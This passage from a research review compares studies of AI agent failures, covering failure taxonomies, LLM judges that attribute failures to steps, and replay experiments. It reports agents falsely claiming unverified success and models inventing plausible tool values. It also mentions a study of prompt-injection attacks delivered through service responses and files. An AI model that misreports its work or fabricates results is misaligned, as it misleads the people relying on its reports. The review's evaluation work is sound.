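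The re-reading treats crashes similarly. Of the 29 hand-crafted runs in its sample, 55% ended with a scripted answer, but it identifies a crash as the origin of failure in none of the 95 runs. An annotator looking for the earliest fault will rarely choose a crash, because it happens at the end.

However, a crash can also prevent an agent from recovering from an earlier error. Most successful command-line runs contain an error that the agent later corrected, and the planning agent might have noticed the missing PDF file if the filter had let it continue. To find out which runs failed because of the crash, someone would have to rerun them from that point without the block. Under the rules of the command-line study, these runs would probably not have counted as agent failures, since they ended abnormally.

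### Eight weeks of a working system

Benchmark runs usually end within minutes or hours, so they cannot show faults that build up over weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents, dated 9 April to 2 June, in a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord.

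| Class | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirk | Correct code fails because the operating system or messaging app behaves unexpectedly | 1 |
| Wrong design assumption | The code relies on a file location or data format that differs in practice | 4 |
| Swallowed or diluted error | The software drops an error message or strips out its cause | 5 |
| Fabrication | The system turns an error or stray text into plausible false output | 4 |
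| Missed step or failed diagnosis | Somebody omits a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool fails without showing it | 8 |

A single malformed character caused one of the fabrications by breaking a request to a language model. A logging mistake then put the resulting error messages where the next model's research notes should have been. That model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the assistant sent to its owner as an ordinary report. Anyone who saw only the report would have called it a hallucination, but it began with a fault in the software around the model.

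Wu's classes describe how an error escaped notice, which may have little to do with its cause. In one incident, the evening digest failed for two days because the backup model provider's free quota had run out. Three layers of software each removed part of the explanation, leaving only the alert "502: Bad Gateway". Wu classes this as a diluted error, but it might count as a system failure in *AgentRx*. The single incident under "platform quirk" therefore doesn't show how often the environment caused failures, and Wu notes six further quirks that occurred as smaller events.

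In the longest failure, the assistant could not back up its files for 60 days because macOS denied access to scheduled jobs. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looked normal. Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output eventually discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure.

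A record like this can show that a mechanism occurs in real use, how long it lasts and how people find it, but not how common it is in other systems, which have different software and owners. This one also leaves out every failure that set off an alarm at once, as many outages would, and every silent failure that nobody has noticed yet. Wu and Claude, which helped to build and run the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators.

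### Faults in issue trackers

Software projects on GitHub offer a much larger record of faults in their issues, where users and developers report problems, and their pull requests, where developers propose code changes to fix them. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed issues and merged pull requests from 40 popular projects and read a sample of 385. The table shows the root causes they identified.

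| Root cause | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema mismatch | One component produces data in a form that another cannot use | 28.0% |
| Dependency drift | A library that the software relies on changes or no longer fits | 21.9% |
| State management complexity | Components disagree about the agent's stored state | 14.1% |
| Model interface instability | The software's assumptions about a model provider's interface no longer hold | 11.6% |
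| Error propagation failure | An error loses its explanation as it passes between components | 8.0% |
| Configuration ambiguity | Components interpret the same setting differently | 4.2% |
| External API instability | The interface of another outside service changes or does not match the code | 3.3% |
| Five smaller causes | Examples are exceeded resource limits and missing credentials | 8.9% |

The percentages are shares of the 361 faults, out of 385, that have a root cause in the published counts. In a survey, 145 practitioners rated the relevance of the fault types at an average of 3.97 out of 5. This suggests that developers are familiar with the faults, but not that the faults occur in these proportions.

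*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) covers problems faced by people who build agents and excludes the frameworks' own repositories. The study labelled 1,268 posts and code snippets from GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face forums. Logic bugs were the most common type, at 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Conflicting or missing software requirements were the root cause of 14.1% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 13.0% on GitHub.

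Unavailable models and services made up only 1.8% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 0.9% on GitHub, and these figures include features that had not yet been released. A broader root cause, "API limitation", made up 10.8% and 3.3%, but it combines downtime with functions that a library or service does not support, so the share for downtime alone is unknown.

These sources over-represent faults in code. People file an issue when they think a developer can fix something. If an agent misunderstands a request, the user is more likely to reword it than file an issue, and an outage often ends before anyone writes a report. Shah and colleagues also excluded user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce, which would remove many brief outages and odd model responses. They required each item to involve Python files or documentation, and 61% of their sample came from frameworks for building agents.

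Issue counts also don't measure how many runs failed, because an issue usually describes one fault, however many runs it affected. An outage that stopped every agent in a company for an hour might produce one report or none, while ten small formatting bugs could produce ten.

### Evidence on changed interfaces

Issue trackers have an advantage over traces because a fix often identifies the version that broke the software. A single trace shows how a tool behaved on one occasion, so an annotator may be unable to tell that it behaved differently the week before. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an update to OpenAI's client library removed support for a setting called "request_timeout", and requests from agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen began to fail.

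Dependency drift, model interface instability and external API instability account for 133 of the 361 faults, or 37%. This probably overstates the share caused by change, because the categories include some mismatches that were there from the start. One project, for instance, could not be installed on Windows because it required a library that had never supported Windows.

The figure is also weak evidence about the causes of failed runs, because at least 44 of the 79 dependency-drift faults appeared as installation or build errors, which usually occur before an agent starts work and so leave no trace of a run. The category closest to a changed tool is external API instability, at 3.3%, and it also includes mistakes in the agent software's own connection settings.

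Failures caused by website changes are even harder to identify. None of these taxonomies has a separate category for them. If a site moved a button and a browsing agent clicked the old location, an annotator would probably conclude that the agent had misread the page. Such failures can also rarely occur in simulated environments like τ-bench's shop.

### Agents that forget when a container restarts

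Developers often package an agent in a container, which holds the program and the software it needs. Platforms such as Docker can routinely stop and replace containers. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, looked for conflicts between this practice and LangGraph, a framework whose agents may need to remember a conversation or wait days for a person's approval.

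The researchers used the documentation of both sides to derive 14 guarantees that a deployment should provide, and they examined the code of 433 open-source agent systems. Of the 265 systems that need to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it if the program restarted, and 41.5% would lose it if the platform replaced the container. LangGraph's production server gives running work 180 seconds to finish after a stop signal, but Docker by default ends the program after ten. The researchers could check this limit in eight deployments, and all eight had kept it at ten seconds.

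To see whether these weaknesses cause real failures, the researchers ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts, replacements and crashes. Of the 16 violations they had predicted from the code, 14 produced the expected failure. The other two did not, because the packaged software contained safeguards that were not visible in the repository. In one system, they stopped a run after the agent had performed an external action, then resent the request, and the agent repeated the action, which is how a shop's agent could issue a second refund.

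These percentages describe systems at risk. Estimating how many runs fail would also require the frequency of restarts, which the study does not measure. But the risk does make failures from lost context harder to label. If the shop's server restarted after the customer had asked to keep the navy jacket, the trace might look as if the agent had ignored an earlier instruction. An annotator would need the server's logs to know that the model never received it.

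Mastouri and colleagues also examined 122 developer fixes for failures of this kind. In 78% of them, developers changed only the application's code, for example by saving conversations to a database instead of to memory. Classifying these failures by their fixes would therefore attribute most of them to faults in the code, even though a routine action by the deployment platform triggered them.

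## How much do the shares depend on who labels and what is counted?

Language models assigned many of the labels behind the percentages so far, including most of those for MAST, the coding sessions and *Agents' Last Exam*. When Barke and colleagues compared a model's labels with human ones, the labels gave the same cause in only 46% to 66% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task. In one set of runs, the model missed the most common cause every time, so its mistakes did not cancel out.

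### A judge that misses the most common cause

Barke and colleagues gave their LLM judge more help than most judges get. A language model first writes rules that the run should satisfy, such as that the number of T-shirts the agent reports must match the lookup result. The system then lists every violation with its evidence, and the judge, GPT-5, uses this list and the category checklist to name the critical error and its cause. On the τ-bench shop runs, the extra help raised the judge's accuracy in naming the cause from 31% to 47%.

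The range of 46% to 66% uses the best of several setups for each set of runs. With the same setup throughout, the range is 42% to 60%. It also depends on the model. The best setups reached 41% to 56% with OpenAI's o3 and 28% to 41% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The τ-bench results show which causes the judge missed. It labelled the 39 runs three times, and the last column gives the average.

| Cause chosen by the human annotators | Runs | Share the judge got right |
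|---|---|---|
| Under-specified user intent | 13 | 0% |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | 8 | 67% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 8 | 100% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 6 | 61% |
| Intent not supported | 2 | 0% |
| Invention of new information | 1 | 0% |
| System failure | 1 | 67% |

The judge missed all 13 runs that failed because of an underspecified request. It labelled about 18 of the other 26 runs correctly, so it could have wrongly given that label to at most eight. A team using this judge alone would therefore have put the share of underspecified requests between zero and 21%, compared with 33% from the human labels, and any runs counted in that share would have been mislabelled.

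The published accuracies do not show which labels the 13 runs received instead. Without the list of violations, the judge used "instruction or plan adherence failure" as a catch-all. If all 13 runs had received that label and nothing else had changed, the category would have grown from 21% to 54% of failures. The team would have concluded that its agent ignores instructions, and might have looked for a model that follows them better when the agent needed to ask more questions.

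Other judges may not have this blind spot. The judge for the coding sessions labeled 15% of episodes "underspecified instruction", and it agreed with the researchers on the cause in 72% of the cases they checked. But overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem in τ-bench. Anyone using a judge's shares needs to know how accurate it is for each cause and how often it assigns that cause wrongly.

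### Finding the step

A judge can also be wrong about where a run failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of labeled failed runs, to measure this. The runs come from Magentic-One and from 126 other multi-agent systems, each assembled by software for a single task. Three experts spent about 84 hours naming the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three settled those by discussion.

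GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps. It did best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5%), and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake (14.2%). The 14.2% is an average over very different runs. In the automatically assembled systems, where no run had more than ten steps, GPT-4o found the step in 15% of runs, or 26% if it also had the correct answer to the task. In the Magentic-One system, it found the step in 7% to 9% of runs, and in almost none of the longest runs.

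Later methods do better but still miss most errors. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the step-by-step method with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, which found the faulty step in 32% of the automatically assembled runs and 19% of the Magentic-One runs. Their own method trains a small model to recognise faulty steps from the internal activations of a larger one. It reached 45% and 33%, the best results in the comparison.

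Some of the remaining errors may lie in the definition. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error with a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust to give a new run, τ(t). The error at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0,

and if several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

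Annotators can blame an error that the agents later repaired. In the Magentic-One run that ended with a wrong file path, the Who&When annotators blamed the failed search at step 3 and commented that the system needed better fallback mechanisms. But the system did fall back on the file agent, so Barke and colleagues blame step 33. Step 3 could still be right under the Who&When definition, because a successful search there might have made the file agent unnecessary. A judge that answers "step 33" would therefore match Barke and colleagues' label but be marked wrong under Who&When's.

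Zhang and colleagues also found that judges can be more reliable about a collection of runs than about a single run. All three of their methods agreed with the experts that the browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent in Magentic-One. Judges may therefore be good enough for estimating shares, but only if their mistakes are scattered. In τ-bench, more than half of the judge's mistakes fell on a single cause.

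### Why some judges score above 90%

Some published accuracies are much higher. In *AGENTTRACE*, Wang (2026) reports finding the right step in 94.9% of 550 failures without using a language model for the diagnosis. But the failures were synthetic, and Wang had placed 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3. A version of the method that used only each step's position still found the right step in 87.3% of the failures. Wang argues that early mistakes do the most damage in real systems too. That may be true, but the distribution of bugs in a real log isn't known in advance.

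Injected errors can leave other clues. In Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, researchers take a successful run, insert an error at one step and let the agents continue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all by an agent that plays text games. A simple word-based classifier that read each step separately picked the faulty step in all 311, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right in 59%. The classifier could not have compared steps, so it must have learned what an inserted error looks like.

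A second clue in the same runs was that the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

On another benchmark, AFTraj, the word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3%. The classifier was better on injected errors (66% to 48%) but worse on the 55 failures that occurred naturally (20% to 55%), so the tie depended on the benchmark's mix of the two. The difference between injected and natural failures probably also partly explains why the ReCast method scores 91% on Who&When Pro but 33% on Magentic-One's natural failures, although the Who&When Pro runs are also much shorter and ReCast had trained on similar ones.

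### When three models agree

Jin and colleagues needed far more labelled failures to train their method than people could easily provide, so they used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to label the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs.

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers named the same step | 766 | 51% |
| Two of the three models named the same step | 346 | 23% |
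| No majority, so a person reviewed the run | 384 | 26% |

A failed run in this collection has 26 steps on average, so three models guessing at random would almost never agree on one. The labeling models' agreement was clearly based on something in the traces, but not necessarily on the cause of the failure. For instance, all three could pick the first step with an obvious error message, and they would then agree on the wrong answer in any run whose real cause came earlier and left no message. People reviewed only the runs without a majority, so a shared mistake in the other 1,112 would have gone straight into the training data.

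When two models named different steps, at least one must have been wrong if each run has a single root cause, but that assumption is doubtful. *DeFA* (2026), a study of automatic diagnosis, reports that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. In 12 of the 28 cases that Wang's method got wrong, more than one step was a plausible root cause.

### Different lists and different runs

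The shares also depend on which labels a judge can choose from, however accurate the judge is. Barke and colleagues applied their method to 1,022 MAST traces, and 7.6% received one of four labels that MAST lacks: invalid invocation, intent not supported, guardrails triggered and system failure. The human annotators gave one of these labels to a similar share, 3 of the 45 held-out runs, most of which come from MAST.

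So, at least by this measure, MAST misses few of the failures in its own traces. It fitted the GitHub failures in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* much less well, as 63% of them had no counterpart in MAST. But the 7.6% figure understates the effect of changing the taxonomy, because two taxonomies can both cover a failure and still describe it differently, as with the jacket run.

The shares also depend on which runs are included. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs from a tool-use benchmark and removed 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. That makes sense for a study of agents' mistakes, but any breakdown of the remaining 88 would attribute no failures to outside causes, which accounted for 12% of the original 100. The command-line study excluded runs that ended abnormally, which had a similar effect on a larger scale.

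A benchmark's designers can also unintentionally determine a share through their choice of tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of attacks in which malicious text reached the agent through a service's response or a local file. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks used service responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data did not show that either route was more dangerous. The choice of tasks may also partly explain the large share of underspecified requests in τ-bench and their absence from self-contained tasks.

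### Repairing the error and running again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp mainly argue that nobody can tell from a finished trace whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Many of the errors in failed runs also appear in successful ones. They propose a stricter standard: researchers must restore the run to the moment when the suspected cause occurred, change only that, and let the agent continue. It counts as a cause if the run now succeeds and would not have succeeded without the change.

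In *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a failed run together with the correct solution and proposes a small correction to the first step, without revealing the answer. The system then reruns the task from that step. If the run still fails, the model restores the original first step and corrects the second, and so on until a run succeeds. The step whose correction worked becomes the label. The team also inserted errors into successful runs, and the two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems.

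A model trained on these labels then gave feedback to existing multi-agent systems, whose performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%, so the labels must contain some useful information. But they identify only an agent and a step, so they don't show what share of failures came from lost context or any other cause in the taxonomies.

Replay is also poor at distinguishing a bad request from a bad response to it. In the jacket run, the agent would have cancelled the right order if it had asked "Which jacket?" or if the customer had written "the green jacket". Because either change turns failure into success, the missing question and the missing detail both count as causes. *AgenTracer* tests only changes to agents' actions, so it cannot identify the customer's wording or a changed tool as a cause.

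Researchers can vary those things too, as the food-delivery team did when it changed only the policy or only the tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite another example, *ChainSWE*, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier work had left it. This difference measures the effect of the inherited code without requiring an annotator to interpret a trace.

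### When runs vary

An agent can succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything. Suppose an agent would succeed in 30% of new attempts from any point in a failed run, and that none of the proposed corrections makes a difference. If a researcher replays the run once from each of five steps, correcting that step each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The researcher would then label a step as the decisive error even though correcting it had no effect on the outcome.

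Trying more corrections per step raises the chance of mislabeling a harmless step. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause of failure if any one of several proposed corrections leads to success. With three corrections, each with the same 30% chance of success, it would count a harmless step as a cause 66% of the time.

The remedy is to replay the run many times with and without the change and compare success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by having the agent choose its action again at one step, continuing the run, and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. This takes many more runs, and the paper validates the method only on two artificial examples with known causes.

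The restored run must also start from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed script in place of a language model so that any difference had to come from the restoration. The simulated tools failed at random. At a 5% failure rate, the restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and at 20% it did so in 20. The saved files were identical, but they did not record the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the tool failures. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

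None of these differences changed the final result, because the script retried any tool that failed. A language model might have reacted differently to an unexpected error, but the experiment did not test this. Live websites and hosted models are even harder to restore, because their operators can change them between the original run and the replay.

Such tests remain rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failure, and each found at most three that restored a working state midway through a run and continued with the same agent. (The models disagreed on how many papers changed anything during a run, with one counting 22 and the other 13.) Nearly all the shares in the literature therefore still come from reading traces.

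### How deployed agents differ

The labelled runs may also differ from those of most agents that companies use. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, although each question had fewer than 86 answers.

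Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

Benchmark runs are usually longer. The median failed run has 36 steps in τ-bench, 33 in the Magentic-One sample and 27 on the command line. These comparisons are rough because studies count steps differently. Still, a person who checks an agent every ten steps would often see it before step 12, when the typical command-line run was lost. With such checks, failures that build up over a long run, such as forgotten instructions or twenty steps spent repairing the wrong problem, should be less common than in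 benchmarks. Flash, an incident-diagnosis system and the only production system in *AgentRx*, fits this pattern, with a median of three steps, each made up of about eight smaller ones.

Other failures may be more common in production. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a newer model can break a workflow built around an older one, so they keep the old model running alongside the new one. A benchmark run cannot show this form of environmental change, because the model stays the same throughout. Several teams also had trouble connecting agents to older company systems with their own security rules, and either limited what the agent could do or deployed it more narrowly.

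The survey does not measure how often any of these problems causes a failure. Its respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional networks and events, and the main results leave out companies whose agents never reached a pilot. The answers are also at least a year old, and agents may now work for longer between checks. Coding agents already seem to, since developers on the command line often hand over large jobs. Still, the shares from 100-step web searches are a poor guide to what will go wrong for a company whose agent follows a fixed sequence and stops for approval after five steps.

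## Which causes dominate when the studies are compared?

None of the five candidate causes is the most common overall in any of the four main studies. Agents more often disregard clear instructions, misread tool output or accept a result without checking it properly. The comparison is rough because the studies count different things and every taxonomy lacks a label for at least two of the candidates.

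### One table for four studies

The table lists the five candidates beside three other causes that recur. MAST's figures are shares of labels, the AgentRx and command-line figures are shares of failed runs, and the coding-session figures are shares of episodes. "No label" means annotators had no way to record the cause, so it may be common or rare in those runs. A "near match" is a label that only partly overlaps with the cause. Where the coding-session study has no matching cause, the table gives a figure for the form of the failure, marked "symptom".

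| Cause | MAST | AgentRx | Command line | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | No label | Near match: 5% | Near match: 8.8% | No label |
| Underspecified instruction | Near match: 6.8% | 12% | No label | 15.4% |
| Lost context | 2.8% | No label | Part of 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Misread intent | No label | 8% | No label | Symptom: 27.0% |
| Coordination breakdown | 5.0% | No label | No label | No label |
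| Clear instruction not followed | 11.8% | 24% | Part of 14.9% | 36.5% |
| Tool output or system state misread | No label | 31% | 4.4% | Symptom: 11.6% |
| Results not checked | 17.3% | No label | No label | Near match, symptom: 22.6% |

MAST's 5.0% for coordination covers resets, withheld information and ignored input. Its 17.3% combines missing and incorrect checks. The 14.9% appears twice because Zhao and colleagues use one label for both ignored and forgotten requirements. The 22.6% is for false reports, many of which claim success that the agent never verified.

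Of these eight causes, failed checks are the most common in MAST, misread output in AgentRx, and disregarded instructions in the other two studies. Disregarded instructions are also the only cause with a figure in every column, and their share ranges from 11.8% to 36.5%. Much of that range could arise because the studies count different units. If the average MAST trace had three different labels, 11.8% of labels would mean about 35% of traces, almost the same as the share of episodes in the coding sessions. Wang and colleagues, who studied public incidents, warn that existing taxonomies classify errors, harms, risks or functionality failures, and that these units are not interchangeable.

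The eight causes cover only about 44% of MAST's labels and 28% of the command-line failures. The two most common causes of command-line failures, unverified assumptions (30.7%) and gaps in knowledge (24.0%), have no row of their own. An unverified assumption might belong in several rows, since the agent may have assumed something about the request, the state of the system or the success of its last command.

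### Pooling the AgentRx runs

Barke and colleagues publish rounded percentages for each of their four sets of runs, but no overall figures. The percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. For underspecified intent, 33.3% of 39 τ-bench runs is 12.99, so the count must be 13, and 19% of 42 Flash runs is 7.98, so it must be 8. The other two sets have no runs in this category, so the total is 21 of 170 runs, or 12%. The same calculation for every category gives this table.

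| Cause of the critical error | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Held-out | Total | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | 8 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 52 | 31% |
| Instructions or plan not followed | 8 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 41 | 24% |
| Underspecified intent | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 12% |
| Invented information | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 10% |
| Misread intent | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 8% |
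| Blocked access | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 6% |
| System failure | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 5% |
| Request not supported by any tool | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4% |
| Malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The total is 169 because the published table gives no category for one held-out run. Including that run could change any share by at most 0.6 percentage points. System failure and blocked access together account for 18 runs, or 11%.

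These totals show what one team found, but they don't estimate how common each cause is among agents in general, because the team chose the four sets in different ways and made them nearly equal in size. The held-out set, for instance, has five runs from each domain, regardless of how often agents fail there.

The ranking would change if τ-bench supplied 70% of the runs and each of the other sets 10%. Underspecified intent would then come first with about 25%, ahead of misread output with 24%. That mix might be more realistic for a company with mostly customer-service agents, but not for one with research agents.

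The columns of the cross-study table are not fully independent either. Of the 45 held-out runs in AgentRx, 35 come from MAST's traces, so some failures are counted in both the AgentRx and MAST columns under different labels.

### Where lost context can hide

Lost context looks rare. It accounts for 2.8% of MAST labels and, under a broader definition, 4.3% of developer episodes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* classes context loss under a capability called "learning", which also covers gaps in knowledge, and that whole capability accounts for only 4.1% of its GitHub episodes.

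All of these figures depend on an annotator recognising that the agent forgot something. Suppose a developer tells an agent never to edit a certain file, and forty messages later the agent edits it. The log may look the same whether the instruction had dropped out of the model's input, the model overlooked it, or the model gave it too little weight. The residual label that Tang and colleagues use, "instruction-following failure", could cover all three. If a quarter of the episodes with that label were cases of forgetting, the share for lost context would rise from 4.3% to about 13%, close to the share for underspecified instructions.

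Bi and colleagues label these possibilities separately. "Insufficient context" means the model's input lacked essential information, "context miss" means the model overlooked something in the history, and "instruction unfollowing" means it didn't do what it was told. The distinction is useful because it separates missing input, which is a problem with the harness, from the model's own oversights. To apply it, an annotator needs to know exactly what the model received at that step.

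An agent that loses track of its goal may also repeat steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When the researchers placed the same tasks within a longer history, success fell below 10%, although the relevant information was still in the context window. The traces suggested that the agents had mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. A MAST annotator would probably label such a loop "step repetition", the most common failure mode in that taxonomy.

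### Other comparisons of taxonomies

Several papers have tried to match one taxonomy's labels to another's, usually starting from MAST. Li and colleagues mapped their failure types to MAST's, which left 63% of their GitHub episodes without a counterpart. They also checked 50 random episodes individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas the mapping left 33 without a counterpart. The two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the result of comparing even the same two taxonomies depends on the method used. Every MAST mode matches at least one of Li's types, and MAST draws finer distinctions between communication failures.

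*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. It combines lost history, conversation resets, ignored input and withheld information into one category, for information that fails to carry over from one step to the next. Applying this mapping to MAST's figures would combine the 2.8% for lost context and the 5.0% for coordination into 7.8%. If the shop in the jacket example replaced its two agents with one, a detail that now disappears in a handoff could still disappear between steps, but it would count as lost context.

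*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private information. It drops MAST's failure modes for lost history, resets and repeated steps, arguing that they presuppose a shared process, though an agent can presumably still forget something in its own context. Other modes change meaning because an act can be loyal to one person and a failure from another's point of view. For instance, an agent negotiating for a buyer should withhold the buyer's highest price, but withholding information would normally count as an error under MAST.

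A missing label may mean that the failure could not happen in the system under study. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) generates a new taxonomy for each system from its traces. It produced 13 labels about agents' roles for a system with specialised agents and none for a simpler system in which one component solves the problem and another verifies the answer. A label may also be missing because nobody thought of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes building a taxonomy that left out the failures that dominated the project's own traces, although public taxonomies covered related ones.

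Albayaydh and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement. They sorted over 60 categories from their 27 papers into six clusters and argue that the overlap between independent taxonomies supports the grouping, though they acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. They map MAST's three groups onto their clusters for coordination and for the validity of benchmark scores. The benchmark cluster is a poor fit for MAST's verification failures, which concern agents that check their work badly rather than whether a benchmark measures ability.

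Some studies appear to agree because they repeat the same numbers. Albayaydh and colleagues quote MAST's superseded shares for its three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents shares for MAST's modes as results from its own traces, but they match the ones the MAST team published in October 2025, except for a 0.1-point difference in one mode. They are almost certainly MAST's figures rather than a second measurement.

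### Do agents mainly mishandle what they already know?

On the command line, 57.9% of failures occurred because the agent mishandled information it could have used. The share was similar in the pooled AgentRx runs, where misread output and disregarded instructions caused 93 of the 170 failures (55%). In both categories, the agent had the information it needed. In the coding sessions, disregarded instructions were more than twice as common as underspecified requests.

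Comparisons with successful runs also suggest that unreliable tools are not the main cause of failure. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed business tasks in ServiceNow, a workplace software platform. API and command-line errors occurred at similar rates in failed and successful tasks, and the model generally recovered from them. The average rates could still be similar if a single error caused the failure in a few tasks. Error counts also do not explain why some failed tasks ended after very few tool calls.

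The rate of poor checking differs much more between successes and failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports incorrect verification in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones for Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. For each model, this was the largest gap of any failure mode. The 52-point gap for Gemini-3-Flash is apparently the "52% increase" in the ITBench post. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and accepts it has verified incorrectly. Still, a sound check would have exposed the mistake while the agent could still act on it.

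### Or do vague requests and poor design lie behind the labels?

The way researchers assign causes favours blaming the agent. An annotator who looks for the earliest unrecovered error searches the steps of the run, and most of those steps are the agent's. A vague request or a badly designed workflow exists before the first step, so it is recorded as the cause only if the taxonomy has a label for it, and the command-line study has no label for either.

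The wording of a label can have the same effect. Li and colleagues call a failure "agentic" if the agent's behaviour was avoidable. But an agent can nearly always avoid trouble by asking another question or checking another file, however poor its instructions are. They also allow a "mixed" label for failures to which both the agent and its surroundings contributed, but only ten of their 1,196 GitHub episodes have it, so most are attributed entirely to one or the other.

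Underspecified requests can also lead models to invent information. Albayaydh and colleagues describe NoisyToolBench, a test in which users leave out details that a tool requires. The models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking for the missing details. An annotator might reasonably record the cause as invention, which accounts for 10% of the pooled AgentRx failures, although a complete request would have prevented the problem. Vague requests also led to 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes in the coding sessions.

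Although the great majority of failed runs are labeled as the agent's fault, experiments suggest that the agent's instructions and harness also affect the outcome. Better instructions ended Granite 4 Small's failures in Roig's database task, and changing the harness doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on the command line.

Li and colleagues' GitHub data are the strongest evidence against blaming agents. They attribute 47.5% of the episodes to causes outside the agent, and two people who independently labelled a sample agreed on where the cause lay with a kappa of 0.71. The most common type of failure, that of an external API or tool, accounted for 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the 397 failures they extracted from academic papers. Planning failures were rarer on GitHub (0.7%) than in the papers (8.1%). Li and colleagues caution that these gaps may reflect what people notice and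 report, a problem with any count from issue trackers.

The two explanations are compatible, because most failures have more than one necessary condition. The labels support the first explanation as a description of what happens during runs with clear tasks. They are much weaker evidence about which fix would work best, since changing the instructions or harness can prevent an error that looks like the agent's own.

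However, vague requests probably do not explain most of the failures in the coding sessions. Underspecified instructions would be a more common cause than disregarded ones only if they explained about 79% of the episodes whose cause Tang and colleagues could not determine. That is unlikely, because the judge most often could not determine the cause of faulty code and false reports, where the request is usually not the obvious problem. System design is harder to assess from labels because none of the four studies treats it as a separate cause. Measuring its contribution requires experiments that change the design and keep the model fixed.

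### Where each candidate cause leads

**Underspecified instructions** are the leading cause of failure in τ-bench's online shop, and they contributed to most of the Claude.ai conversations with friction. They are much less prominent in coding.

Misread intent was the most common failure in MonitrLLM's chatbot conversations. In code editors, it was a close second to constraint violations. On the command line, constraint violations were about twice as common as misread intent.

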